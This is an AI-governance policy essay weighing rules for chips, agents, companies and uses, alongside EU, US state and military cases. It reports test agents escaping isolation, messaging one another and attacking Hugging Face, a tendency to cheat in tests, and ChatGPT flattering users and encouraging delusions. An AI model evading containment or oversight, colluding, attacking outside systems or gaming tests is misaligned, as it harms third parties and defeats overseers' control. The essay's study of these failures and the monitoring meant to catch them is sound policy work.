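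Three more mechanisms depend on hardware. For example, a provider's promise to run a model only in Europe is only as reliable as the evidence of where its chips are. Seven mechanisms have no hardware counterpart, including the limits on tools and the isolated environments that matter most for agents. A meter on a chip counts operations, which look much the same whether an agent is writing a report or breaking into a company. Hardware controls are therefore a poor substitute for agent rules in the cases from July. They may still be the best option outsiders have against a hostile state, as long as that state needs foreign chips.

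### Which focus would have caught these?

| Focus | OpenAI's break-in | Anthropic's misconnected tests | The false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | No | No |
| People | Only if staff had noticed and spoken up | Same | Same |
| Models | Partly | Partly | Unlikely |
| Companies | Perhaps, through required containment | Perhaps, through checks on partners | Perhaps |
| Agents | Probably, within hours or days | Probably, at the first connection | Probably, by blocking live forms |
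| Deployment | No | No | Perhaps, through checks by the website |

Rules that apply at release would have missed the model that primarily drove the July incident, which was an internal prototype "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Better testing might have revealed the tendency to cheat, and Anthropic's edited transcript shows that a test can do this. But in July the test itself was the dangerous activity. OpenAI had removed safeguards that its public models have and given the agents far more computing time than customers get, so a law that simply demanded more tests of this kind could have made a break-in more likely.

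Controls on running agents had the best chance of stopping these incidents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but more than 50 of them exchanged over a thousand messages within hours. Software that watched for contact between them could have ended the run on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. At Anthropic, a simple rule to stop the test if it reached the internet would have been enough. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and its isolation of models under test.

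OpenAI and Anthropic could have installed such controls earlier, but nobody required them to. Rules for agents therefore need to be backed by a duty on the company, and an outsider needs to check that the monitor is on. Both companies also wanted to fix the problem, whereas an operator who wanted the break-in to happen would have left the monitor off.

### California sues, Brussels prepares

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's own findings may help the state. Forlini reports that OpenAI found unintended communication among its agents had risen sharply during training, and that it admits it had early signals. OpenAI can answer that nobody intended the behaviour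 and that it invited outsiders to investigate. A court will have to decide how much a developer should have foreseen when few people had seen agents act this way.

A judgment for California could affect companies that no AI statute covers, because any firm that runs agents could be careless in the same way. It could also interest insurers. Boddy and Joseph suggest that insurers should charge more for agents that are more independent and persistent, much as car insurers once pushed for airbags. But liability works only if the victim can find out whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face found out because OpenAI came forward. Without such a disclosure, a victim would have to rely on the logs and identifiers.

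The EU's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic arose from the same incidents. If the AI Act's exemption for testing before release covers those incidents, the Act requires developers to run adversarial tests on their most capable models but has few rules for what happens when a test affects systems outside the laboratory. The Act itself gives victims no right to sue, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other European law or wait for the regulator to act.

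## Rules for the settings in which AI is used

The EU's AI Act fits the break-ins of July 2026 badly, partly because its drafters wrote much of it for ordinary uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring loans and marking exams. Rules of this kind depend on what people use a system for and what happens to other people when it goes wrong, not on how much compute the model took to train or how much its developer spends. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay IEEE Spectrum published in February 2026, favors this approach.

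### One model, two settings

A language model can't distinguish a customer who sells shoes from one who steals passwords, because the persuasive email it writes for each may be identical. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) makes the same point with cars. A regulator who ranked them by horsepower would watch heavy Ford pickups driven carefully through a city at 10 mph rather than small Fiats raced by inexperienced teenagers at 90. A medical model trained on North American hospital records may do badly in a rural African clinic, and it may be far too small to reach any compute threshold.

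Officials at the point of use can also measure harm directly instead of through a proxy. US agencies adopted one such measure for hiring in 1978:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most successful group

If a program passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio is 0.7. The agencies' rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The calculation is the same for an AI system as for a typing test, and it doesn't have to change when chips get faster.

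Supporters add that existing agencies know their sectors. A May article in Fortune (2026) argues that testers cannot foresee every tool an agent will use after release, so regulators should watch consequential activities continuously, as they do driving and medicine. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, reach a similar view from building DBOT, a team of agents that values companies in the style of a well-known finance professor. They consider hard guarantees about such systems practically impossible and want guardrails on their use and consequences. A bad valuation does far more damage when a pension fund relies on it than when it is discussed in a seminar.

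The argument about agencies is the weakest part of the case for these rules. Agencies' knowledge helps only if they use it, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases that rest on unequal results, which the impact ratio measures. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object that governments keep stretching laws written for other industries, and want Congress to create a new expert agency. Some products also don't clearly belong to any existing agency, such as a chatbot that helps with homework, discusses symptoms and keeps a lonely person company.

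A focus on use also affects developers. Frazier and Reddie want them to disclose what their training data covers, so that an industry body or the US testing centre can rate a model for particular settings. Ratings could expire, faster in some fields than in others. The developer would do much of the work, although the standard would depend on how the hospital uses the model.

### A job application under the AI Act

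The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and does not regulate most systems. For chatbots and some other systems, it mainly requires disclosure. The strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* uses, such as software for sorting CVs, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it on 5,000 applications for 100 jobs. Recruitment is on the Act's list, so the program is presumably high-risk, whatever the size of the underlying model. The company could try to claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, which might cover a tool that only converts CVs to a common format. But the exemption never applies to software that profiles people, and ranking applicants by how well they would probably do the job is profiling.

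| Stage | Software company (the *provider*) | Supermarket chain (the *deployer*) |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Assess risks, examine training data for bias, write documentation, build in logs and human oversight | None |
| Entering the market | Check its own compliance, sign a declaration, register the system in an EU database | None |
| In use | Monitor performance, report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, tell applicants, keep logs for at least six months |
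| After a rejection | Correct the system if it is faulty | Explain the program's role to an applicant who asks |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The same |

The division of labour is sensible, since only the provider can examine the training data and only the supermarket knows whom it rejected. But for recruitment software the provider assesses itself, with no outside inspector. Human oversight will probably also be limited. Reading 5,000 applications at two minutes each takes about 167 hours, and the supermarket bought the program to avoid that work. Its staff will look at the top few hundred names, so they will never see a good candidate whom the program ranks 3,000th.

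### Late standards and postponed laws

None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Parliament voted on 16 June to postpone them, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on 29 June. The change took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

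Stand-alone systems such as the CV program must now comply by 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned. AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply by 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Machinery is now largely exempt from the Act, and the Commission can add AI requirements under the machinery rules instead, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

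The main reason was missing technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, so companies were waiting for the standards. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cites member states' delays in setting up their supervisory bodies.

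Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The table above seems to support this, since nearly everything in it will still apply in 2027. The amendments did narrow some duties. AI now counts as a *safety component* only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, which excludes AI that merely makes a product more convenient. Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it. In the meantime, a rejected applicant can still rely on discrimination law and on European data protection law, which restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone.

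In May 2024, Colorado's legislators passed the first broad American law on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. It required reasonable care to avoid discrimination and obliged many of the businesses using the software to complete impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that begins in January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments and relies mainly on telling people when software influenced a decision about them.

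A narrow law can start on time and still achieve little. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit with impact ratios. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their software, so outsiders can't tell which of the other 373 were breaking it. A city also can't easily find enough staff to inspect them all.

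### Why organisations may set the pace

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a much wider case for looking at use. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but through people and organisations. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, each of which has its own limit on how fast it can happen. They think most benefits and risks arise when organisations put AI to use. If so, a sudden jump in model capabilities matters less than it appears to, and officials have time to respond.

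Their best example is a tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, that predicts *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor had already noticed. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, of which about 2,550 involved sepsis. It missed two thirds of those cases. It raised alarms in about 7,000 stays, and only about one in eight alarms was correct.

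The hospital found this by checking the model's predictions against its own patients. Measuring the model's size would not have revealed it, so the example is good evidence for testing AI where it is used. It is weaker evidence that organisations are naturally cautious, because hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool before anyone published such a check.

The economic evidence concerns how quickly new technology raises productivity. Electric power stations had been running for nearly 40 years before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey paper estimates the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The ratio of gain to hours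 implies an assumption that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more. At that rate, the share of hours worked with AI must rise by four percentage points to add one percentage point to productivity.

Two years later, productivity still had not jumped. Output per hour in American business was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is at the low end of its range over the previous two years and about the average since 1947. By Mozilla's measure, the length of task that the best closed models can complete has been doubling every 5.5 months, so capabilities are clearly growing faster than productivity. The productivity figure can't show how long this gap will last, because a country still reorganizing its offices around AI would have the same figure whether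 the gains were three years away or thirty.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November while launching a research organisation to pursue it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, whereas the 2025 essay rejected scenarios of very rapid takeoff. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace, but they criticise people who end their analysis there. For example, if AI finds drugs faster and clinical trials become the bottleneck, someone should work out how to test drugs faster without making the trials less safe.

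The theory has limits as a guide to risk. Slow organisations delay the benefits of AI and the harms of using it inside organisations, but they don't delay a criminal, who can use a hacking tool without reorganising a workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected developers to demand reliable behaviour from a system before trusting it with anything consequential. But in July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents the means to attack real computers, in a test it wrongly believed was sealed.

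### Resilience in practice

Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to spread whatever governments do, so in their 2025 essay they call *resilience* the most neglected defence. They use a definition from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm." Their proposals include protecting the free press, early-warning systems, reports of accidents, and more technical expertise in government. Most of these would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. The exceptions are measures that spread AI widely, including open-weight releases. Kapoor and colleagues concede that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously anyway. Someone whose main concern is loss of control would reject that advice but could still accept the rest.

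In cyber defence, resilience largely means repairing flaws before attackers use them. Suppose a software company publishes a fix and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it every *h* days. After *t* days:

share still exposed = (1/2)^(t/h)

If half of the remaining vulnerable computers are patched every 30 days and attackers have a working exploit after five days, 89% of the computers are still exposed. If automatic updates shorten the 30 days to three, the share falls to 31%. This protection doesn't require anyone to know which model the attackers used or to persuade them to obey a rule.

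The British institute found leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the best models in cyber skills, a lead that defenders could use. If they get the best model first, find a flaw with it and publish a fix at once, then by the same arithmetic only about 6% of the computers are still exposed after four months, even at the slow 30-day rate. But some hospitals run machines that nobody updates, and attackers can learn from a published fix where to look. Resilience therefore also means keeping offline copies of data, separating networks so that one infected laptop doesn't stop the operating theatre, and practising how to work without computers. This too takes public money and staff, but the US cyber defence agency lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025.

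Companies that make DNA to order are one of the most promising places to act in biosecurity. Someone who has designed a dangerous organism on a computer still has to build it, and many suppliers check orders against known threats. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins and ran tens of thousands of variants through the screening software, which missed many of them. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The test was run entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful.

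Screening protects little if a customer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, so governments would have to make it compulsory. The next defenses are monitoring sewage for new diseases, stockpiling protective masks and producing vaccines faster. If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier means catching it at a quarter of the size. But resilience is a better answer to hacking than to engineered disease, because software companies can repair millions of computers overnight and no one can do that for human bodies. Rules on models work better against engineered disease, because removing dangerous training data is more effective for biology than for hacking.

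### The burden on adopters

The main objection to rules on use is that so many people have to follow them. Under the Texas bill HB 1709, as Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, even an employer who used a language model to draft a job description might have had to write an impact assessment and a risk plan. They expect companies to respond by moving decisions about AI up to senior management, which discourages the scattered experiments that firms use to learn what a new technology is good for.

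As a rough illustration, if 10,000 firms each assess three tools and each assessment takes 40 hours, the work takes 1.2 million hours, or more than 600 people working for a year. By contrast, rules on the largest models apply to only about a dozen organisations. The bill exempted businesses that the federal government classes as small, so a corner shop would have been exempt, but a regional hospital chain might not have been.

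This is a strong objection to paperwork, but a rule on use can simply prohibit something. Texas replaced HB 1709 with a law that bans, among other things, developing or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. That law requires hardly any paperwork from an honest employer. But intent is hard to prove, and a program can treat women worse without anyone intending it, so a law like that probably wouldn't cover the CV program in the earlier example.

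### Criminals, hostile states and harm that comes early

Rules on use don't stop people who are willing to break them. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so gains from lighter duties on developers, replies that the law punishes a murderer whatever the weapon and doesn't regulate how people make hammers. But governments do regulate the makers of explosives and many medicines, where one misuse can do great harm. A person misusing AI could also attack far more targets at once than a person with a hammer. Punishment deters people who expect to be caught, so it has little effect on a hacker in a country that won't extradite, and none on that country's own intelligence service.

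In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin writes that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that no single government can control its development, which dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions are pursuing. Those numbers overstate how many developers matter at the frontier, but the point holds for the developers behind it, since a rule on American developers doesn't bind Chinese ones. This is a stronger argument for resilience, which protects a hospital from attackers in any country, than for rules on use.

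The other serious complaint is that a lawsuit or fine comes too late if the harm is a pandemic. Supporters can answer that many sector rules apply before any harm occurs. Drug regulators require trials before a sale, and nuclear regulators license a plant before it runs. That answer works for a power station buying an AI control system, but not when the danger arises inside a laboratory before anyone has bought anything, as in July, or when training leaves a model inclined to deceive its users.

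A legislator could stretch use-based rules to cover AI research by listing it as a high-risk use. A developer that let a model write code and run experiments would then have a deployer's duties towards its own staff and the outside world. This makes sense, but those duties would apply to almost the same companies as rules for frontier developers, so it would in effect be entity-based regulation. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) is probably right that risks in the industries using AI matter as much as those of frontier models. It is probably also right that developers can't manage the industry risks alone, but this doesn't show that the industries can manage them without developers.

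### Children and ChatGPT

Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

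The same chatbot that helps an adult draft a letter may harm a distressed thirteen-year-old, so the risk depends partly on who uses it. It also depends on design choices, such as how agreeable the model is and what it does when a conversation turns to self-harm. OpenAI trains the model, designs the product and runs it, so there is no hospital or bank to carry a deployer's duties. It withdrew an update in April 2025 because the update had made ChatGPT too flattering, and conceded that August that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Parents can't fix either problem, though they can take away a child's phone.

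Legislators who set out to regulate a use therefore end up with rules about the product. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to chatbots that offer companionship. It requires design features, including a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide and, for users the company knows are minors, a reminder at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. The EU's new ban on fake sexual images also covers the product. A user breaks it only by using AI to make such images, but a provider breaks it by selling a system that can foreseeably produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the duties for CV software, which suggests that legislators move faster when the harm is obvious and the rule is short.

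The lawsuits also show that old laws can apply to a new product. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers generally has to prove that its claims were misleading. This is easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, because a suicide usually has several causes and the company holds most of the records. The lawsuits also put little burden on the thousands of adopters, since one company can change the product for everyone. But the cases will take years and follow harm that has already happened, and a verdict about what OpenAI advertised may not do much to clarify how a safe chatbot for children should behave.

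### The school in Minab

When a government uses AI, the body that would enforce the rules may be the one that broke them. In the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) relays reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

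Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

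The reports and the denials can both be partly true. If the records still showed the building as a military site, a careful officer could have made the same mistake without AI. AI could still have contributed by raising the pace. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working around the clock would have about 72 minutes for each, and planners had presumably prepared many of them weeks earlier. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove that nobody checked. Investigators would need the system's logs to find out whether anyone had time to compare the record with a recent photograph.

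The strike is also evidence against the idea that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes kill people. Adoption did take nine years, as the Pentagon started Maven in 2017, but once the system was in place, the military could use it on a huge scale in a single day.

No other focus does better here. Neither a compute threshold nor a test before release would have revealed a problem with a model that correctly summarises intelligence from wrong records. The law of war already governs use: it forbids deliberate attacks on schools and requires feasible precautions, whatever tools the attacker uses. But it lacks an enforcer. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, and American courts have been reluctant to intervene. When an American warship using the Aegis air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives sued the government and the companies behind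 the system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the deaths had happened in combat.

For a time, Anthropic itself set the most specific limits on military use of Claude, and the Defense Department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. The paper expresses doubt that Congress can write detailed rules in advance for all the choices that go into a government AI system. Congress can still demand the logs and the findings on Minab, and Democrats will have the power to subpoena them when they take control of both houses in January 2027.
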